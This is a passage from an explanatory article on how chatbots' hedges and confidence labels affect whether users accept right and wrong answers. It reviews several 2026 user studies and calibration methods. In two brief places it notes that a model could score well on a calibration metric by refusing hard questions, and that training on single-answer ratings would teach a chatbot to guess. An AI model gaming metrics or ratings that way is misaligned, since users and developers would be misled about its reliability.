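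$$\text{gain}=(1-a)\,h\,d_w-a\,f\,d_r$$

The term before the minus sign counts the errors people avoid because of a hedge, and the term after it counts the right answers they reject because of one. When $d_w$ and $d_r$ are equal, the gain is positive only if more than half of the hedged answers are wrong.

Suppose a chatbot hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, and each hedge makes users 25 percentage points less likely to accept the answer. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers.

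| Share of answers that are right (invented figures) | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged | Share of hedges on errors | Errors avoided | Right answers lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 80 | 60% | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| 90% | 60 | 90 | 40% | 15 | 22.5 | −7.5 |
| 95% | 30 | 95 | 24% | 7.5 | 23.75 | −16.25 |

The chatbot is equally good at spotting its own errors in every row. But hedging helps at 80% accuracy and does harm above about 86%, because a more accurate chatbot has fewer errors to flag and more right answers to flag by mistake. To break even at 95% accuracy while still flagging 60% of its errors, the chatbot could hedge only about 3% of its right answers.

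The harm depends on treating the two mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer is $c$ times as bad as rejecting a right one, each wrong acceptance avoided counts $c$ times, and the hedges in the bottom row do more good than harm once $c$ is above about 3.2.

### Hedges with good and bad aim

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows the same hedge targeted in two ways. The study used a puzzle in which a person, the Helper, sees a target pattern of four blocks and tells an AI, the Worker, which pieces to place. The Worker sees 24 similar pieces but not the pattern, so an instruction such as "the pink piece" may fit several of them.

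The researchers showed 210 adults in the United Kingdom recorded games played with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Participants took the Helper's role and judged the Worker's moves one at a time. They could proceed, undo the move, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Proceeding counted as accepting the move. Each person saw one of five versions of the Worker's messages.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
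|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges placed by an oracle | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. The Worker often repeated the Helper's vague wording, which gave people nothing to check. A precise description helped a good deal, even without a hedge, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. It didn't change how confident the Worker sounded (85.7 out of 100, against 85.5), so the improvement came from the content.

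The "oracle" was a procedure that knew which moves were wrong and added hedges to about half of them. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell significantly, from 59% to 34% (p = 0.014), about the same size as the 25 points in the invented example. Acceptance of right moves fell from 79% to 74%, which was not significant. Because none of the right moves were hedged, this comparison doesn't measure how a hedge affects acceptance of a right answer.

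A real chatbot has no oracle. For the fourth version, the researchers asked the model separately how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one, and measured how spread out those probabilities were with a quantity called entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{24}p_i\ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero if the model puts all its probability on one piece, and about 3.2 if it spreads the probability evenly over all 24. The researchers added a hedge whenever entropy was above 1.34, roughly the value for an even split among four pieces.

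Of the 42 moves this rule hedged, 29 were wrong and 13 were right. Hedging reduced acceptance of the wrong moves from 57% to 41%, and of the right ones from 87% to 49%. For each person who judged all the moves, that is about 4.6 errors avoided (29 × 0.16) and 4.9 right moves lost (13 × 0.38). The hedges therefore lost about as many right moves as they avoided errors, even though 69% of them were on errors. The simple rule about half of the hedges fails here because acceptance fell much more for the right moves. This is probably because their descriptions matched the instructions, so people would have accepted nearly all of them without a hedge, and acceptance had further to fall.

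The data don't fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that such hedges "can do more harm than good". The fall in acceptance was not significant for wrong moves (p = 0.22) or for right moves overall (p = 0.09), and the paper reports the fall for the 13 hedged right moves without testing it. The model's hedges were, however, worse than the oracle's. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong moves was 10 points with the model's hedges and 37 with the oracle's, a significant difference.

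Hedges placed at random would have fallen on wrong moves almost as often as the actual hedges did (69%), because the Worker was wrong on about 64% of the moves in the study.

Newer models did somewhat better on a larger set of moves. Poelitz and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, each playing once from images and once from text, with a simple rule that hedged a move whenever entropy was above its median. The rule hedged 57% to 68% of the wrong moves but also 41% to 48% of the right ones. In five of the six cases, fewer than half of the hedged moves were wrong. If a chatbot that is right 95% of the time matched the best of these rates, hedging 68% of its wrong answers and 41% of its right ones, only 8% of its hedges would fall on errors.

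Mistakes caused by similar-looking pieces were especially hard to flag. When the researchers made the instructions vaguer, errors rose from 0% to 77% and entropy rose with them. When they instead added pieces that looked like the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% but entropy barely changed. The model often moved most of its probability to one lookalike instead of dividing it among them, and was nearly as confident in the wrong piece as it had been in the right one. A rule based on the model's uncertainty will tend to hedge answers to unclear questions and miss these confident mix-ups, which are also the errors readers are least likely to catch.

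### How readers respond to signs of confidence

The puzzle study suggests that a hedge can affect right answers more than wrong ones. In a much larger experiment, hedges affected both about equally. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the versions of the answers were wrong. Some people saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence saying that few sources agreed.

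People rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, and those marked as low confidence 3.62. Right answers also got 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so marking an answer as high rather than low confidence raised its rating as much as being right did. The researchers found no significant interaction between confidence and correctness, so there is no evidence that low-confidence marks lowered the ratings of wrong answers more than those of right ones.

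The effect was small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Readers at Irvine reacted far more strongly to "I am not sure", but they saw 40 answers at different levels of certainty and could compare them. Warren's participants saw only one answer, so they couldn't know how confident the chatbot usually was. They may also have interpreted the same sign of confidence differently from one another. In interviews with eight AI users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as a sign that the system had already checked its facts. Someone who thinks "85%" means "verified" has less reason to check an answer than someone who expects three in every 20 such answers to be wrong.

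After telling people whether the answer was right, the researchers asked again how much they trusted the chatbot. The differences between types of indicator, already small, were no longer significant, as one would hope, since people who know whether an answer is right no longer need an indicator. The level of confidence still had a small effect. On a 5-point scale, trust fell by an average of 0.57 among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious indicators may be safer. That fits the older finding that a mistake damages a confident witness's credibility more, though people who saw high confidence also started with more favourable views and so had more trust to lose.

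Labels had a stronger effect when people could use them to decide whether to change an answer. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw the answer of a simulated AI that was right on ten puzzles, and could change their own answer. The paper refers to "confidence scores", but participants saw short Italian sentences equivalent to "the system is highly confident", "moderately confident" or "slightly confident". These sentences described the system and were attached to its answers, so the study is weaker evidence about hedges within a chatbot's own prose.

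On eight puzzles the label suited the answer, with high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. On those, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the AI's answer. On seven puzzles the label was misleading, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. (The other five had the middle label.)

Everyone saw the same AI and the same 20 puzzles in the same order, so this is not a comparison between a well-calibrated AI and a badly calibrated one. The eight puzzles may have differed from the seven in difficulty or in how often the AI was right. An AI that is always wrong and always reports low confidence has perfectly suitable labels, but nobody can gain much from it.

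The study is more useful for showing how labels changed behaviour. Its measure of undue caution is the ratio of times people who were wrong kept their answer to times they switched to the AI's right one. This was 0.53 when the AI was highly confident and 5.96 when it was only slightly confident. For people who were right, the ratio of times they gave in to the AI's wrong answer to times they resisted it was 0.46 with high confidence and 0.14 with low. A low-confidence label protected people from some errors but also led them to reject a lot of good advice, which is the loss that $d_r$ stands for.

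People also rated the advice as more useful when the label was confident (2.48 out of 4, against 1.87 for low confidence). Whether the label suited the answer made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). A developer who relied on users' ratings of usefulness would therefore mostly be measuring their preference for confidence.

### How well models' words track their confidence

If a model's wording reflects how reliable its answers are, it should hedge wrong answers more often than right ones. Some researchers compare the wording with whether the answer is right. Others compare it with how sure the model is, which they estimate by asking the same question several times and seeing how often the answers agree.

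In 2024, Gal Yona and colleagues compared a model's hedges with the consistency of its answers and found that the two didn't match, whatever the prompt. Tao, Yeh and colleagues compared wording with correctness in ten models and reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025).

To turn wording into numbers, the researchers first paid people to rate 10,000 sentences written by four language models for how confident each one sounded, from 0 to 100, with five ratings per sentence. They then trained a small model to predict the ratings, and its typical error was about 7 points. This makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers had thrown out about three quarters of the 50,000 ratings for falling outside the range that their most careful raters gave. Ordinary readers disagree much more. The researchers say that either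 30% or 70% would be a reasonable reading of "I believe the answer is apple".

They then tested the models on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, using two prompts. One only asked the question, and the other also told the model to hedge when it was uncertain.

| Model | AUC, ordinary prompt | AUC, told to hedge | ECE, ordinary prompt | ECE, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
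| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

With the ordinary prompt, the wording of four of these five models was no better than chance, or only a little better, at separating right answers from wrong ones. Telling the models to hedge raised the AUC of all ten, but by very different amounts. Claude Sonnet 4 improved a great deal and GPT-5 hardly at all. When GPT-5 gave its confidence as a number, its AUC reached 0.72, so it had information about its errors that its prose didn't reflect.

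Two features of the test limit what the table shows about everyday use. Tao and colleagues counted a refusal as zero confidence when they calculated the AUC, so a model could score well by declining hard questions rather than by wording its answers carefully. The questions were also so hard that GPT-5 mini got only about 20% of them right, and when most answers are wrong, most hedges fall on errors almost automatically. The same model's hedges could do harm on easy questions, as the table of invented figures shows. All these models are also at least a generation old.

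A model could still use hedges consistently in its own private way. If it always wrote "perhaps" when it was 80% sure and "probably" when it was 60% sure, users could learn its habits, as people learn that a certain colleague's "should be fine" means trouble. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such habits in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each model and set of questions, they calculated the average confidence that went with each phrase $E$:

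$$\text{MIC}(E)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s\,\text{containing}\,E}\text{conf}(s)$$

MIC stands for marker internal confidence, and $S$ is the number of sentences that contain the phrase. To measure the confidence in a sentence, $\text{conf}(s)$, the researchers had the model answer the question several more times and took the share of new answers that didn't contradict the sentence. If a model wrote "I think" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the MIC of "I think" would be their average, 0.7.

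The habits were fairly stable within one set of questions but less so across different kinds. A phrase's average confidence on one batch of questions predicted the model's confidence on new questions of the same kind with an error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. For different kinds of question, the error was 0.12 to 0.29. For several models, the same phrase also went with lower confidence on the sets of questions where the model made more mistakes. "Probably" may therefore deserve less trust in an answer to a hard question than in an answer to an easy one.

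Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order from one set of questions to another, with correlations of about 0.7 or higher (1 means an identical order). But much of that agreement came from unhedged sentences, which the researchers had counted as one more "phrase". Without them, the correlation dropped from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it held steady for a smaller Qwen model. Users of most of these models could reasonably treat a hedged sentence as less certain than an unhedged one, but they would learn much less from the choice between "perhaps" and "likely".

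### Ways of matching the wording to the confidence

Simply telling the model to hedge when it is unsure can work well, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning before answering also helped. GPT-5's wording matched its accuracy better with about 1,000 tokens of reasoning than with none. Liu and Cohan also tried a more elaborate prompt that told models they had good insight into their own uncertainty. Earlier work had found this useful for matching human readings of hedges, but here it bunched the confidence levels behind different phrases more closely together, so the choice of phrase became even less informative.

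Tao and colleagues also trained a model to hedge by default, so that users wouldn't have to ask for honest wording. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer each of 200 questions ten times, and measured how much the answers agreed in meaning. They sorted the results into five levels, from high confidence to complete uncertainty. Stronger models then wrote sentences that expressed the answer at each level, and the researchers paired each question with 40 sentences at its level. They trained Qwen3-8B on these 8,000 pairs.

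After training, the AUC of the model's wording rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google, and the ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.28. On SimpleQA, where the training questions came from, the AUC rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, and telling the untrained model to hedge did better (0.66). It is odd that training helped more on questions of a different kind from those it used, and it is hard to say why from one small model and two tests.

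A third approach leaves the model alone and edits its answers. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. The model answers the question 20 times, and another model groups the answers by meaning. The share of answers in the largest group gives an estimate of confidence, and the procedure keeps one answer from that group.
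2. A formula corrects the estimate, using questions whose right answers the researchers know.
3. The procedure searches a list of hedging phrases, each with a record of how confident it tends to sound, and picks the five closest to the corrected confidence.
4. A language model rewrites the answer using those phrases as a guide.

The rule that Steyvers and colleagues simulated at Irvine, which attached one of three fixed phrases to each answer, is a simpler version of the same idea. The main addition is the correction in step 2. If $\mu$ is the original confidence and $\mu'$ the corrected one, then

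$$\ln\frac{\mu'}{1-\mu'}=w\,\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}+b$$

where the researchers choose $w$ and $b$ to fit the questions with known answers. For example, if $w$ is 1 and $b$ is −1, a confidence of 0.9 becomes about 0.77 and a confidence of 0.6 becomes about 0.36.

Yeh and colleagues tested the procedure on five open models and three sets of questions. When they used agreement among the 20 answers as the source of confidence, a version of ECE for the wording fell by 45% to 59%. When they fitted the correction on one set of questions and applied it to another, this ECE fell by 30% to 62%. They also introduced faithfulness divergence, which penalises a misleading tone more heavily when readers would agree on how confident it sounds. This measure fell by up to 66%.

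These large improvements are mostly in calibration. If $w$ is positive, the formula keeps the answers in the same order, so any gain in telling right from wrong has to come from the estimate in step 1. That estimate will miss errors the model makes every time, such as a widespread misconception, because all 20 answers will agree.

The researchers also used three language models instead of human readers to rate how confident the rewritten answers sounded. They sensibly checked the models' ratings against the human ratings that Tao and colleagues had collected, but this doesn't show whether people would make better decisions with the rewritten answers. Answering every question 20 times is also expensive for a service with many users.

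### What an answer without a hedge signals

If a chatbot hedges its wrong answers more often than its right ones, its unhedged answers become more trustworthy. In the first row of the invented table, the chatbot gives 720 right answers and 80 wrong ones without a hedge, so 90% of its unhedged answers are right, compared with 80% of all its answers. Readers who understood this would trust an unhedged answer from this chatbot more than one from a chatbot that is right equally often but never hedges.

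The reassurance people take from an unhedged answer could matter more than the hedges themselves. If the absence of a hedge raised acceptance by 5 percentage points, then over 1,000 answers people would accept 36 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones, a net gain of 32, compared with 10 from the hedges. But if accepting a wrong answer is more than nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, the extra acceptance does more harm than good. The gain would also be smaller if people already accept nearly all plain statements, as they did in some of the experiments on tone.

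Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested whether people draw this kind of conclusion from refusals, the strongest way of admitting doubt. They showed 599 US adults 18 questions with answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. Depending on the group, the AI refused to answer zero, two or four questions. It answered half of the remaining questions correctly.

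People did not find an AI's answers more accurate when it sometimes refused to answer (p = 0.79), and they did not think it sounded more confident in them. They still rated right answers about 0.8 points higher than wrong ones on a 5-point scale.

They had no reason to, though, because the researchers rotated the refusals across the questions, and the answers that remained were wrong half the time in every group. The study shows that people don't automatically take a refusal as evidence of good judgment. It didn't test whether they would learn to trust a chatbot's plain answers more if it refused the questions it would have got wrong, and participants got no feedback to learn from.

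Other experiments disagree on whether hedging some answers makes people trust the unhedged ones more or less. People who saw Kim's impersonal hedges agreed slightly more with the unhedged answers than people who saw no hedges. In the puzzle study, the oracle's hedges seem to have made people more suspicious of everything, because acceptance of the wrong moves it left unhedged also fell, from 51% to 37%. With the model's own hedges, acceptance of unhedged errors rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. None of these shifts is reliable enough to include in the gain formula, so its estimate could be too high or too low.

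People were most satisfied with right answers, then with wrong ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they recognised the wrong answers as less accurate. Being wrong lowered an answer's satisfaction score by about 0.75 points on a 5-point scale, while refusals scored about 1.9 points below the average answer. Giving a short reason, such as having found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when there were two of them, but made no significant difference when there were four.

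A developer who trains a chatbot on ratings of single answers would therefore be teaching it to guess. But ratings of the AI as a whole didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.70), except that people who strongly disliked uncertainty preferred the AI that never refused. These people were also worse than others at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.
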